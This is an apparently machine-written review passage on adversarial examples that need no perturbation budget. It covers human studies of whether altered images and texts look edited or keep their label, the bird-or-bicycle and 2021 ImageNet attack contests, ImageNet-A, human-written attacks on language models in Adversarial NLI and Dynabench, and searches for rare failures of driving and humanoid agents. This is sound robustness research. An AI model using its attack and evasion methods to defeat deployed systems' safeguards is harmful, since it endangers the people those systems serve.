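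Changes in the images' true class probably do not explain most of the failures. The query attack without guidance raised the average error of the adversarially trained models from 16.8% to 90.4%. To account for that whole increase, the attack would have had to change the class of nearly three quarters of the photographs, but the printed examples largely keep the object, pose and background. There is therefore good evidence that these classifiers fail on natural-looking pictures.

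The exact success rates and the ranking of the attacks are much less certain. In the attacks on certified defenses, people rejected 11% to 13% of the generated digits, which were far easier to judge than ImageNet photographs. Errors of that size would exceed both IDATA's lead over ACA and the 6-point gain from guidance toward the runner-up. Only some of these attacks have independent human ratings.

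## Studies of how people see and label adversarial inputs

When there is no perturbation budget, people have to supply the correct label, or at least confirm that the original one still applies. Their answers depend on the question, how long they can look, and which answers they can choose from. Much of the research has also asked people whether a picture or text looks altered, which is a separate question from what its correct label is.

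### Whether people notice the change

In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues tested whether people can tell real photographs from adversarial pictures made by six attacks. Three of the attacks change colors: Hosseini and Poovendran's hue and saturation shift (SemAdv), Bhattad and colleagues' recoloring attack (cAdv) and Natural Color Fool (NCF). The other three use diffusion models: DiffAttack, ACA and AdvPP, a probabilistic attack by Zhang and colleagues. All six had to fool the same ResNet-50, adversarially trained with an l_infinity budget of 4/255, on the same 2,966 ImageNet photographs.

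A total of 346 people completed the study. Each saw 50 unaltered photographs and 50 pictures from a single attack, and rated every picture from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). To take part, they had to pass a color vision test and spot the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. The study used six more pictures to check whether they were paying attention.

| Attack | Attack success rate | Mean rating, altered pictures | Mean rating, real photographs | Gap |
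|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| SemAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |

If an attack's pictures pass for real, their ratings should be close to those of the photographs. An ordinary significance test can't establish this, because it assumes that the two averages are equal and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. If they don't, the averages may be equal, or the study may be too small to detect a difference. If the measured gap is 0.5 points with a standard error of 0.4, for example, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.28 to 1.28. The gap is not significant, but the true gap could still be more than a point. Researchers who accepted such a result as proof could make any attack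 look imperceptible by asking fewer people.

Fazlija and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, which assumes that real and altered pictures are rated differently unless the data show otherwise. Let D be the mean rating of the real photographs minus that of the altered pictures. The test assumes that D lies outside the range from −0.2 to 0.2, so an attack passes only if the data reject both D < −0.2 and D > 0.2. The margin of 0.2 comes from simulations of how much the average rating of real photographs varies between groups of participants.

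No attack passed the equivalence test. Failing it doesn't by itself prove that people notice the change, but the p-value for rejecting D > 0.2 was 1.000 for every attack, so a test for a gap above 0.2 would have been highly significant. Even the smallest gap, for AdvPP, was more than five times the 0.2 margin.

NCF fooled the classifier on 92.2% of photographs, but its pictures received the lowest rating. AdvPP received the highest rating and fooled the classifier on only 8.1%. Fazlija and colleagues conclude that success against a model does not correlate with imperceptibility. But in their data, the rank correlation between the success rates and the ratings of altered pictures is about −0.83, which suggests a trade-off, although six attacks are too few to be sure.

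AdvPP and ACA also made people doubt the real photographs, which these two groups rated lower than the other four groups did. They took around 23 minutes, compared with 18 or 19 for the others.

The study was a demanding test for the attacks because participants knew they were looking for alterations. The robust classifier may also have required larger changes than an ordinary classifier would have.

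### Cheaper substitutes for human raters

One such study with human raters costs about £215 per attack. Fazlija and colleagues also gave the rating task to GPT-4o, a model from 2024, for at most about $5 per attack. It rated 96% of the real photographs as real, and 89% to 95% of the pictures from SemAdv, cAdv, NCF and DiffAttack as modified. But it rated only 61% of ACA's pictures and 29% of AdvPP's as modified, and gave AdvPP's an average rating of 0.50. GPT-4o can therefore screen out crude attacks, but it was least reliable on AdvPP, which people also found hardest to detect.

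Automatic quality scores did worse. When Fazlija and colleagues combined eight of them into one ranking, NCF came first, AdvPP fifth and ACA last. The Fréchet distance, calculated with the same formula as FID but a newer network, was 147 for NCF and 1,865 for AdvPP (lower is better). Sample size may explain part of this reversal, because the distance tends to be larger for small sets of pictures. AdvPP produced only about 240 successful pictures, compared with about 2,700 for NCF.

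TOPIQ, an automatic score that compares each picture with its original, agreed best with people, but its correlation with their ratings of individual pictures rarely exceeded 0.3 and was close to zero for three of the attacks. Automatic scores are therefore weak evidence that a paper's pictures look natural.

### An unnoticed change and an unchanged label

The formal definition in *SCOOTER*, by Fazlija and colleagues, requires that people give the altered picture the same label as the original and that they do not notice the change. A rating of "definitely modified" relates only to the second condition, because it does not indicate what the picture shows. The 2018 contest proposal by Brown and colleagues requires only an unambiguous label, but *SCOOTER* cites it as a source for both conditions, which blurs the distinction between them.

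A picture can fail the test of imperceptibility but still pass the test of label preservation. One of NCF's pictures shows a green lizard with prominent, unrealistic red coloring. Someone can see at once that it is edited and still recognize a lizard. The reverse is also possible, since replacing a photograph of a cat with a real photograph of a dog would arouse no suspicion but make the label "cat" wrong.

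The relevant test depends on the attacker. A disguise meant to fool both a guard and a camera has to look normal, but a pirated video of a boxing match only has to be watchable.

The poor ratings therefore do not make the classifier safer against an attacker who can submit visibly edited pictures. If people still recognize the objects in NCF's pictures, the classifier gave wrong labels to clear inputs, which is a failure under definition (b). The study cannot confirm that people recognize them, because participants rated only realism and did not name the objects. Recognition is more doubtful for ACA's pictures, which Fazlija and colleagues describe as entirely new images that often show the main object in an abstract form.

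### Perturbations that affect people

Asking people to name the object is an imperfect solution, because the attack may influence them too. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this with 38 people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. Participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by random patterns, and then had to choose between two answers, such as cat or dog. The attack changed pixels by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255 and had to fool ten networks at once. These networks included a layer that imitates the blur at the edge of human vision.

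People made more mistakes on these pictures than on control pictures, which contained the same perturbation turned upside down. The effect was clear for cats and dogs and for broccoli and cabbage, but borderline for spiders and snakes. In another condition, neither available answer was right. For instance, people saw an airplane with a perturbation toward "dog" and had to answer "cat" or "dog". People chose the attacker's class more than half the time, so the perturbation did more than make the pictures harder to see.

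Elsayed and colleagues conclude that they fooled people rather than changed the true class, because viewers without a time limit generally still give the original answer. This argument treats the label people give without a time limit as the true one, so it would not work for an attack that also changed that label. The researchers acknowledge that research on such attacks would need a better standard than human labeling.

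Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit and used smaller perturbations in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same picture, each altered toward a different class. They had to say which looked more like a cat, for example, even if the picture showed an omelet. When pixel values changed by at most 2 out of 255, participants picked the version altered toward that class 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that was not used to create the alterations picked it 85.3% of the time.

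This bias is real but has little effect on how people label pictures. People answering the question have to rely on faint evidence because the picture's obvious content doesn't help them choose. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to classify single pictures directly, they made few errors even with changes of up to 16. Larger changes can have a small effect. In an untimed test with cats and dogs and a budget of 32, the error rate was 13.5% with the perturbation and 8.9% with the flipped control.

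Perturbations from a robust network have much stronger effects. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, allowed an l_2 change of up to 30 on color pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, which is a root-mean-square change of about 8% of the range of each color value. Two ImageNet pictures are typically about 130 apart, and random noise of size 30 does not stop people from recognizing objects. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal.

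Perturbations from an ordinary ResNet-50 had almost no effect on people's answers. With perturbations from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. When the attack aimed for a particular animal, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. Blending in a photograph of the target animal, with the same limit on the size of the change, had no such effect. The perturbations disrupted people's answers about equally often at viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds.

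Gaziv and colleagues interpret this as a weakness in human vision. For scoring a classifier, a more natural interpretation is that many of these pictures now show a different animal, or no clear one. On that reading, a robust classifier that changes its answer along with people has made no mistake. The experiment limited viewing time, so some participants might have recognized the original animal with more time.

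### Altered text

Readers can always see changes to the words in a text, so attacks on text try to preserve the meaning instead. Many replace words with supposed synonyms until the classifier changes its answer. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined two such attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. In one film review, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier changed its answer from positive to negative, and many readers would also call the altered review negative.

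Morris and colleagues asked people whether each attack's changes to a text preserved its meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). They required an average of at least 4 ("agree"). TextFooler scored 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. Morris and colleagues argue that earlier studies got better results partly because they asked whether the two texts were "similar", and sentences that differ in one word can look similar but mean opposite things. In a separate test, people told TextFooler's sentences from real ones with 69.2% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

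They then tightened TextFooler's automatic limits on word and sentence similarity and added a grammar checker. The average ratings for meaning rose to between 3.94 and 4.18 on three sets of reviews, and people's accuracy at spotting altered sentences fell to 58.8%. But the attack success rate on five data sets fell from between 85.0% and 95.1% to between 5.3% and 14.8%. Some of the changes that the stricter limits ruled out probably preserved the meaning, because automatic similarity is only a rough guide to it, so the lower figures may underestimate how often a valid attack exists.

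*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports a larger study, with 378 participants and nine word-replacement attacks on film and service reviews. Participants judged whether each text was positive or negative, and whether a computer had altered it. They flagged 60.3% of the adversarial texts as altered. The table shows how often participants gave the original label.

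| Texts | Original label |
|---|---|
| Unaltered reviews | 88.8% |
| IGA | 87.5% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% |
| FGA | 84.2% |
| PWWS | 74.8% |
| BERTAttack | 71.1% |
| PSO | 63.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% |
| CLARE | 55.4% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% |

Dyrmishi and colleagues infer that the attacks changed people's understanding of the 28% of texts that received a different label. That is too high, because people also disagreed with the official label on 11% of unaltered reviews, so the attacks account for only about 17 points. For BAE and CLARE, however, people did little better than chance, so many reported successes against classifiers are probably not classifier errors.

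TextFooler did much better here than in the earlier study because a change of meaning often leaves the sentiment intact. How well an attack preserves the label also depends on the task. In *AdvExpander* (2020), people correctly labeled only 71.5% of TextFooler's examples on QQP, where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Replacing "mechanical" with "mechanised" in "mechanical engineer" wouldn't affect the sentiment of a review, but it can change the meaning of a question.

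Dyrmishi and colleagues found no significant difference between unaltered reviews and those altered by IGA, Kuleshov, TextFooler or FGA. This doesn't prove that the attacks preserve labels as well as leaving the reviews unaltered. Proving that would require an equivalence test like the one in *SCOOTER*.

### Collecting reliable labels

A labeling protocol first needs a stated criterion that fits the threat model. If the attacker only has to preserve the content, judges should say what the input shows or means, regardless of whether it looks edited. If the attacker must also avoid suspicion, judges should answer a separate question about whether the input looks suspicious.

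Several people should label each input, and the protocol should set in advance how many of them must agree. Suppose each judge is wrong 11.2% of the time, as with the unaltered reviews, and their errors are independent. A majority of five judges would then be wrong on about 1.2% of inputs. Brown and colleagues' contest requires all its judges to agree. With five judges, that rule would make it extremely rare for a wrong label to be accepted, but all five would be right on only about 55% of inputs, so many valid inputs would be excluded.

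This calculation is too optimistic for adversarial inputs, because a perturbation can push everyone toward the same wrong answer. If most people misread a picture after a brief look, adding judges won't help. Judges therefore need as much time as they want, and the protocol has to treat their unhurried answer as correct. Unlimited time resolves most cases like those of Elsayed and colleagues, where the effect depended largely on a short exposure.

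Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, reported that people can predict how a machine will label an adversarial image. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, attributed much of this agreement to educated guesses from a short list of answers. When they controlled for the answer options and the choice of images, agreement fell to near chance.

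Someone who must choose between "cat" and "dog" will label an airplane as one of them, so judges need an "ambiguous" or "neither" option. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin et al., 2019) gave people such an option when they judged whether two sentences were similar in its human check of the TextFooler attack, but only two people did each task. Inputs that judges call ambiguous should count neither as successful attacks nor as correct answers by the model. Researchers should also report the number of ambiguous inputs, because an attack that mostly produces them could still have a high success rate on the few that remain.

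## Open contests and failures found by people

An open contest can also test a model without a perturbation budget. Anyone may look for a failure by any method, and human judges decide whether the input is valid. *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) announced such a contest on behalf of Google Brain. Defenders would submit classifiers that tell birds from bicycles. Attackers could submit any picture of a bird or a bicycle, including new photographs, 3D renderings, montages and the output of generative models. A defense would be broken if its classifier confidently labeled even one bird as a bicycle, or the reverse.

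Other contests of the time kept to small changes. AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Untargeted Attack Track)* (2018) asked attackers for the smallest perturbation that would fool a classifier. Brown and colleagues estimate how little of the input space such contests cover. They count 256 possible values for each of the 52,441 pixels in a picture of 229 by 229, and about 32 values per pixel within an l_infinity budget of 16. The 40,152 ImageNet test pictures and everything within that budget around them therefore make up at most

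40,152 × 32^52,441 / 256^52,441

of all possible pictures. This comes to about 1 in 10^47,354, which is even smaller than the 1 in 10^4,494 printed in the paper. But nearly all possible pictures are noise, and the new contest would have excluded those too.

### How the rules replace the budget

People have to label a picture that doesn't start from a labeled image. At least three labelers (called taskers) would look at each submission, and all had to answer "definitely yes" for one class and "definitely no" for the other. By giving either answer, a tasker also affirmed that no other tasker would disagree. The object also had to fill at least half of the picture, be fully visible, and be a real bird or bicycle, not a toy or a drawing, though photorealistic renderings were allowed. These conditions exclude, for example, a bird riding a bicycle.

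The unanimity requirement excludes many valid pictures, but an attacker can upload a similar one, and teams could submit up to ten a day. Wrongly accepting a picture would do more harm because it would end a defense's run, so defenders could appeal to a review board.

The organizers chose birds and bicycles because people can reliably label almost any picture of them and ordinary models reach perfect accuracy on an ordinary test set. They also wanted a task that nobody could solve with a hand-written program. Otherwise they would have had to require entries to use machine learning, and the best entries would have been borderline cases under whatever definition of it they chose.

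Attackers would receive the trained model and all its source code, because the goal of the contest was a model that makes no confident mistakes, and secrecy would only have made the mistakes harder to find.

Nobody can search every picture, so the contest also needed a rule for when to stop. Every few weeks, the review board would "stake" promising defenses by offering a small prize for breaking them. Teams could also stake their own defense with their own money. The first staked defense to survive 90 days would win half the prize pool, and the other half would go to attackers. The organizers would publish all attacks every week, and each new defense had to withstand all earlier attacks.

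If a model survived for 90 days, that would show only that the people who tried to break it had not found a failure. The strength of that evidence depends on how many people tried and how hard. The organizers had not yet set the size of the prize pool. Similar doubts apply to the bounties developers later offered for breaking language models.

### The incentive to abstain

A defense could answer "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. Only a confident wrong answer would break it. The theoretical guarantees for arbitrary inputs also rely on abstention.

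A defense could abstain on at most 20% of the pictures used to check that the model is useful, and had to classify the rest correctly. The organizers planned to keep these pictures private, which would prevent a defender from winning by programming a model to recognize them individually and abstain on everything else. Someone could still learn about the hidden set by submitting many defenses and comparing the results, so the organizers reserved the right to run further tests.

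The contest allowed defenses to abstain on anything that looked manipulated. A defense that won this way would have deserved the prize, because reliably detecting attacks is a hard problem. But the rules required answers only on ordinary photographs, so a model that abstained on every bird in an unusual pose could win, and an attacker would get no credit for making a model abstain on a clear picture. Whether this matters depends on the application. Brown and colleagues give the example of a home assistant that can ask its owner when it isn't sure who should receive a message, but a car that can't determine whether there is a pedestrian ahead has fewer good options.

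### The warm-up and the fate of the contest

Before the contest proper, the organizers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks:

- SPSA makes small l_infinity changes. It estimates the gradient by comparing the model's output probabilities on slightly different pictures. The test used 1,000 pictures.
- The spatial attack is Engstrom and colleagues' grid search over rotations and shifts, also with 1,000 pictures.
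- The Boundary attack sees only the model's decisions. It moves along the border between the two classes toward the original picture, to make the l_2 change as small as possible. The test used 100 pictures.

The scoreboard is still available in Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, an index entry that reproduces the project's page. It gives accuracy at 80% coverage, meaning that the model answers on 80% of the pictures. "Corruptions" are common kinds of image damage that don't depend on the model.

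| Model | Date | Unaltered | Corruptions | Spatial | SPSA | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN (Qin and Uesato) | December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TRADESv2 (Zhang and Li) | January 2019 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Undefended ResNet, trained on ImageNet | September 2018 | 100% | 99.2% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Undefended ResNet, trained on birds and bicycles | October 2018 | 98.8% | 74.6% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |

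The option to abstain barely helped the undefended models against SPSA, because they gave wrong answers with high confidence. It may have helped against rotations. The ImageNet ResNet kept 92.2% accuracy under rotations, while Engstrom and colleagues' ImageNet network, which had to choose among 1,000 classes and could not abstain, kept 31.4%.

LLR_ADV_TRAIN's perfect scores do not show that it would have survived the contest. The warm-up's three attacks were fixed in advance and limited to small pixel changes or to rotations and shifts, so it did not test whether a model can withstand arbitrary pictures. Brown and colleagues had warned that uninteresting defenses could pass, and built one that completely stopped both pixel attacks. It adds a little random noise to each picture and reports a probability of exactly 1 for the winning class and 0 for the other. The noise keeps moving the border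 that the Boundary attack tries to follow, and the rounded probabilities leave SPSA no gradient to estimate. Neither change makes the underlying model harder to fool. The defense fails against the spatial attack, which tries every combination of rotation and shift.

In April 2020, the organizers wrote that Qin and Uesato claimed to have solved the warm-up. The organizers were checking the entry with their advisory board and preparing to launch the full contest. The last change to the project's code dates from September 17, 2020, according to both Ecosyste.ms and Good First Issue's *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, a listing updated in December 2025. There appears to be no public record that the full contest opened, that anyone won a prize, or that the organizers announced a cancellation. Nobody appears to have run the planned test of whether a classifier can avoid every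 confident mistake, even when it only has to tell birds from bicycles.

### The 2021 ImageNet competition

A contest with "unrestricted" in its name took place in 2021, but only attackers competed. Alibaba's *CVPR-2021 AIC-VI* (2021) invited teams to submit altered ImageNet pictures up to five times a day between January and April, for a first prize of $20,000. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, report about 100 teams and 3,007 submissions.

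The organizers picked 15,000 pictures that the target models classified correctly, 15 from each ImageNet class, and divided them among three stages. The targets were undefended networks, apart from some padding and blurring of the input. In the first two stages, a program calculated the score as

100 × ASR × √(1 − min(FID, 200)/200) × √(1 − 2(D − 0.2)).

ASR is the attack success rate, and FID is computed against the original pictures. D is the perceptual distance LPIPS between each picture and its original, clipped to the range 0.2 to 0.7. An attack with an 80% success rate, an FID of 50 and an LPIPS of 0.3 would score 100 × 0.8 × 0.87 × 0.89, or about 62. At an LPIPS of 0.7 or more, the score is zero regardless of the success rate.

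In the final stage, the teams' programs ran on 5,000 unseen pictures. Five people compared each successful picture with its original. If a majority thought the content had changed, the picture scored zero. Otherwise, its score was its average quality rating out of five, divided by five, so the maximum total score was 5,000.

| Team | Success rate, second stage | Program's score, second stage | Final score | How the attack limits the change |
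|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRandom | 82.8% | 74.9 | 2,210 | Smallest l_infinity budget expected to work |
| GoodAdv | 76.0% | 57.3 | 2,114 | Most changes in fine detail |
| DemiguiseWoo | 76.6% | 63.3 | 1,861 | Penalty on LPIPS and pixel distance |
| Advers | 80.0% | 66.3 | 1,816 | l_infinity budget of 32/255 |
| fangzheng00 | 80.0% | 56.4 | 1,805 | l_infinity budget of 16/255 |

The winning team tried budgets of 4, 6, 8, 12, 16, 32 and 64 on the usual pixel scale. It had no access to the target models, so it designed each picture to fool one group of eight networks and tested it on another eight. It stopped raising the budget once the second group gave the correct class a probability below 1%. The fourth-placed team tried many kinds of attack in the first stage and chose l_infinity noise because it scored better.

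The contest set no formal perturbation budget, but its scoring rewarded small perturbations. LPIPS penalizes distance from the original, and the top quality rating was for pictures that looked basically the same as the original. This explains why three of the five best teams used the standard l_infinity norm. The results therefore provide little evidence about what an attacker could do with complete freedom.

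The final stage does show the value of human ratings. GoodAdv ranked fourth among these teams by the program's score but second after people rated the pictures. The winner's pictures had an average quality of 2.85 out of 5, and GoodAdv's had 2.3. Together with the final scores, these averages imply that the winner fooled the models about 78% of the time and GoodAdv about 92%.

Chen and colleagues say they included LPIPS to stop contestants from submitting pictures found online, which they call meaningless for their competition. Such a picture would have been a valid attack under the rules of the bird-or-bicycle contest.

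### Natural adversarial examples

Before the competition, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, had already built a test set from pictures of this kind. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. Hendrycks and colleagues chose classes that nobody should confuse, so a typical error is to mistake a Persian cat for a candle, not one terrier for another. They collected the pictures as follows:

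1. Download pictures that users of sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr have labeled with one of the classes.
2. Run two ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of each picture. Delete the picture if either network classifies any crop correctly or gives the correct class more than 15% confidence.
3. Keep at most 15 pictures for each pair of confused classes, so that no single kind of error dominates.
4. Pick clear pictures that show only one of the classes by hand.

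The researchers started with 81,413 pictures of dragonflies. Keeping only those the networks misclassified left 8,925, and limiting repeated confusions left 1,452. The researchers kept 80 of these, though they could have found hundreds more. The method needs no gradients and changes no pixels. It resembles Goodfellow's search for a strange setting in which to photograph an apple, but it searches photographs that other people have already taken.

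The researchers kept only pictures that fooled ResNet-50 classifiers when they built ImageNet-A, so a low score for ResNet-50 is inevitable. A newly trained one got 2.17% right. The scores of other models are more informative. DenseNet-121 got about 2% right, and DeiT-base, a transformer with a very different architecture, got 28.2%. Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% right on normal ImageNet pictures of the same classes, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people get about 90% right on ImageNet-A. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 got 1.68% right, so robustness to small perturbations did not help here.

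The networks made many of the errors because they relied on the background. They associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds and snow with shovels. As an alligator swam through a video, the predicted class jumped between cliff, lynx and fox squirrel. Training on 80% of ImageNet-A did not clearly improve accuracy on the other 20%. Training first on ImageNet-21K (about 14 million images) raised ResNet-50's accuracy to 11.41%.

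A companion set, ImageNet-O, tests whether a model has low confidence on pictures that belong to none of the classes it has learned. A ResNet-50 confidently assigned each of the set's 2,000 pictures to one of those classes. Hendrycks and colleagues mixed these pictures with ordinary ones and measured how well low confidence identified them, on a scale where guessing scores about 17% and perfect detection scores 100%. ResNet-50 scored 16.2% and DeiT-base 24.8%, so abstaining at low confidence would have given little protection against such pictures.

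Newer models have largely caught up on ImageNet-A. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives accuracies between 69.3% and 87.3% for five image encoders that match pictures with class names without specific training on ImageNet, and the best is close to the estimate for people. But the pictures were selected to fool ResNet-50, so they are a transfer attack on any other model. They have also been public since 2019, so some may have been in the newer models' training data. Researchers would have to repeat the search with one of these encoders as the filter to find out how easily an attacker could fool it.

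Keeping only the pictures a model gets wrong also concentrates labeling errors, as *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports for vision benchmarks. Suppose 1% of downloaded pictures have the wrong label and a model correctly classifies 90% of the others. The model appears to fail on nearly all the mislabeled pictures and on 10% of the rest. Mislabeled pictures then make up 0.01/(0.01 + 0.099), or about 9%, of the apparent failures. This is why Hendrycks and colleagues had graduate students memorize the classes and check the pictures by hand over several months.

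### Adversarial NLI and Dynabench

In the search for dragonflies, people only selected existing pictures, but people can easily write new text and watch how a model responds. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used this approach for natural language inference, where a model reads a passage and decides whether a second statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither.

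Paid writers received a passage and one of the three labels, and had to write a statement that fit the label but fooled the model. They saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and had up to five tries per passage in the first round and ten in later rounds. Two other people then checked every statement that had fooled the model, and a third broke ties. Writers earned a bonus for confirmed errors. One passage described the assassination of a Mexican journalist, and the writer stated that another individual had "laid waste" to him. The right label was "definitely correct", but the model answered "neither".

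After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a stronger model on the collected examples and started again. The last column of the table gives the test accuracy of one RoBERTa model trained later on data from all three rounds and on older data.

| Round | Model under attack | Apparent errors | Confirmed errors | Average tries | Final RoBERTa model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT-Large | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.4 | 73.8% |
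| 2 | Group of RoBERTa models | 16.6% | 8.1% | 6.4 | 48.9% |
| 3 | Stronger group of RoBERTa models | 17.5% | 8.6% | 6.4 | 44.4% |

Human checks confirmed about half of the apparent errors, so counting all of them would have made the models look about twice as vulnerable as they were.

This procedure is adversarial training with people as the adversary, and its benefits were limited. The rate of confirmed errors fell by more than half after the first round, though part of this drop may be due to the switch from BERT to RoBERTa. The rate did not fall further in the third round, partly because Nie and colleagues added news, fiction and other kinds of text. On Wikipedia passages alone, it fell to 6.9%. But the RoBERTa models trained on the first two rounds got only 20.4% of the third round's test examples right, below the 33% expected from guessing. The same models were about 93% accurate on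 SNLI, an older test of the same skill. Under the bird-or-bicycle rules, one confirmed error would have been enough to defeat the models, and writers in the third round took less than five minutes on average to produce each one.

Newer models have long since replaced BERT and RoBERTa, so these scores are of historical interest. A high score for a current model on the same examples would show that it handles statements written to fool the models of 2019, but a writer with access to the current model might still be able to fool it.

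*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the method into a permanent platform so that the test could change along with the models. People use a web browser to look for examples that a chosen model gets wrong but another person gets right. These examples meet failure definition (b), a wrong label on a clear input, with the second person supplying the correct label. The platform started with four language tasks, and *Dynatask* (2022) let researchers set up new ones. *Beat the AI* (2020) had used the same approach for questions about a text, with three progressively stronger models.

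A changing test doesn't become obsolete as quickly, but its results are harder to compare. Nie and colleagues point out that a lower error rate indicates a better model only if the writers are equally good and the passages equally difficult. If a new model has half the error rate of an old one, it may be more robust, or the writers may have been less skilled or less motivated. To find out which, researchers would need the same writers to attack both models, with the same passages, pay and number of tries.

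## Searching for failures of agents in simulators and games

In Adversarial NLI and the bird-or-bicycle contest, people had to confirm the right answer for every input. A system that acts over time can fail in ways that people don't have to label, because a simulator records when a car hits a wall and the rules of Go determine who has lost. The tester searches over whole situations, such as a stretch of road, the behavior of other drivers, or an opponent's moves. For this reason, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) recommend simulators for research beyond norm balls in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*.

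### Why random tests miss rare failures

Uesato and colleagues tested agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards). Some steered a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if they hit a wall. Others had to keep a simulated human body standing from a random starting pose and failed if it fell.

The median humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes (runs from start to finish). The chance of seeing no fall in N random episodes is (1 − 1/110,000)^N. This is 91% for 10,000 episodes and still 6.5% for 300,000, about as many as the agent's training used.

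Random testing is even less practical for a real car. If one accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving, the manufacturer must test-drive at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident the car is worth deploying.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Uesato and colleagues instead train a network f to predict the probability that the agent fails from a given starting situation. The finished agent fails too rarely to provide enough examples, so f learns from earlier versions of the same agent, which failed more often. Collecting these examples takes no extra work because they come from the agent's own training. The network is also told how far training had progressed when each example was produced.

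The tester draws many random starting situations, runs the agent only from the one that f rates as most dangerous, and repeats until the agent fails. For the median driving agent, this took 5 episodes, compared with about 1,000 for random testing. For the humanoid, it took 33 instead of 110,000. The median reduction in episodes was 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. Including the time to train f, the search was 27 and 61 times faster, respectively.

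A simpler method replays the situations that caused failures during training. It needed about 10,000 episodes to find a failure for the median humanoid agent, but it found none for one agent, which had learned to handle those situations and still failed in others.

Difficult tests exaggerate the failure rate, so the tester has to correct for them. Importance sampling does this by weighting each failure. If a situation x occurs with probability p(x) in the simulator's normal distribution and q(x) in the tests, the estimated failure rate is

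(1/n) Σ cᵢ · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where cᵢ is 1 if test i ended in failure and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose one track in 1,000 has a sharp bend where the car crashes 10% of the time, and the car never crashes elsewhere. The true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and 1,000 random tests have a 90% chance of showing no crash. If the tester instead takes half of the 1,000 tests from tracks with a sharp bend, about 50 tests end in a crash. Such tracks are 500 times as common in these tests as in the normal distribution, so each crash counts as 1/500 of a crash. The estimated failure rate is (50 × 1/500) / 1,000, which is again 1 in 10,000.

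The estimate is correct on average for any q that gives every possible failure some chance of appearing. It varies least when q is proportional to p · √f, where f is the true failure probability, so a situation four times as likely to end in failure should appear twice as often relative to its normal frequency. Uesato and colleagues needed 750 driving episodes instead of 11,000, and 15,000 humanoid episodes instead of 510,000, to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate with 95% confidence.

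Better estimates also help developers choose between agents. Of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, 36 never fell during random testing, so the tests could not rank those 36. The version chosen using f was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

The method assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures. If f wrongly rates a dangerous situation as safe, the tests will rarely include it, and the estimate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues expect most of f's errors to be overestimates of danger, because f learned from weaker agents. But if no training episode had triggered a backdoor, f would have no examples of that failure to learn from.

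### Adaptive stress testing

Uesato and colleagues choose only the starting situation. Adaptive stress testing also controls what happens at every later step. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, look for the most likely path to a failure:

maximize p(x₀ | s₀) · p(x₁ | s₁) · … subject to the run ending in failure.

Here sₜ is the state of the simulation at step t, and xₜ is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or another driver's swerve. The search has to account for likelihood because it can almost always find some failure. For instance, an oncoming car can swerve into the tested car's lane at the last moment.

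A reinforcement learning program picks the disturbances. At each step it receives log p(xₜ | sₜ) as its reward, so less likely disturbances give it a lower reward. It receives a fixed bonus if the run ends in failure, and otherwise a penalty that depends on how far the run was from failure. With a large enough bonus, the program first finds a failure and then makes it as likely as possible. It doesn't distinguish minor failures from severe ones.

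Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions, and reported the most likely near-collisions to its developers. They also ran ACAS X and its predecessor side by side to search for encounters in which only the new system failed.

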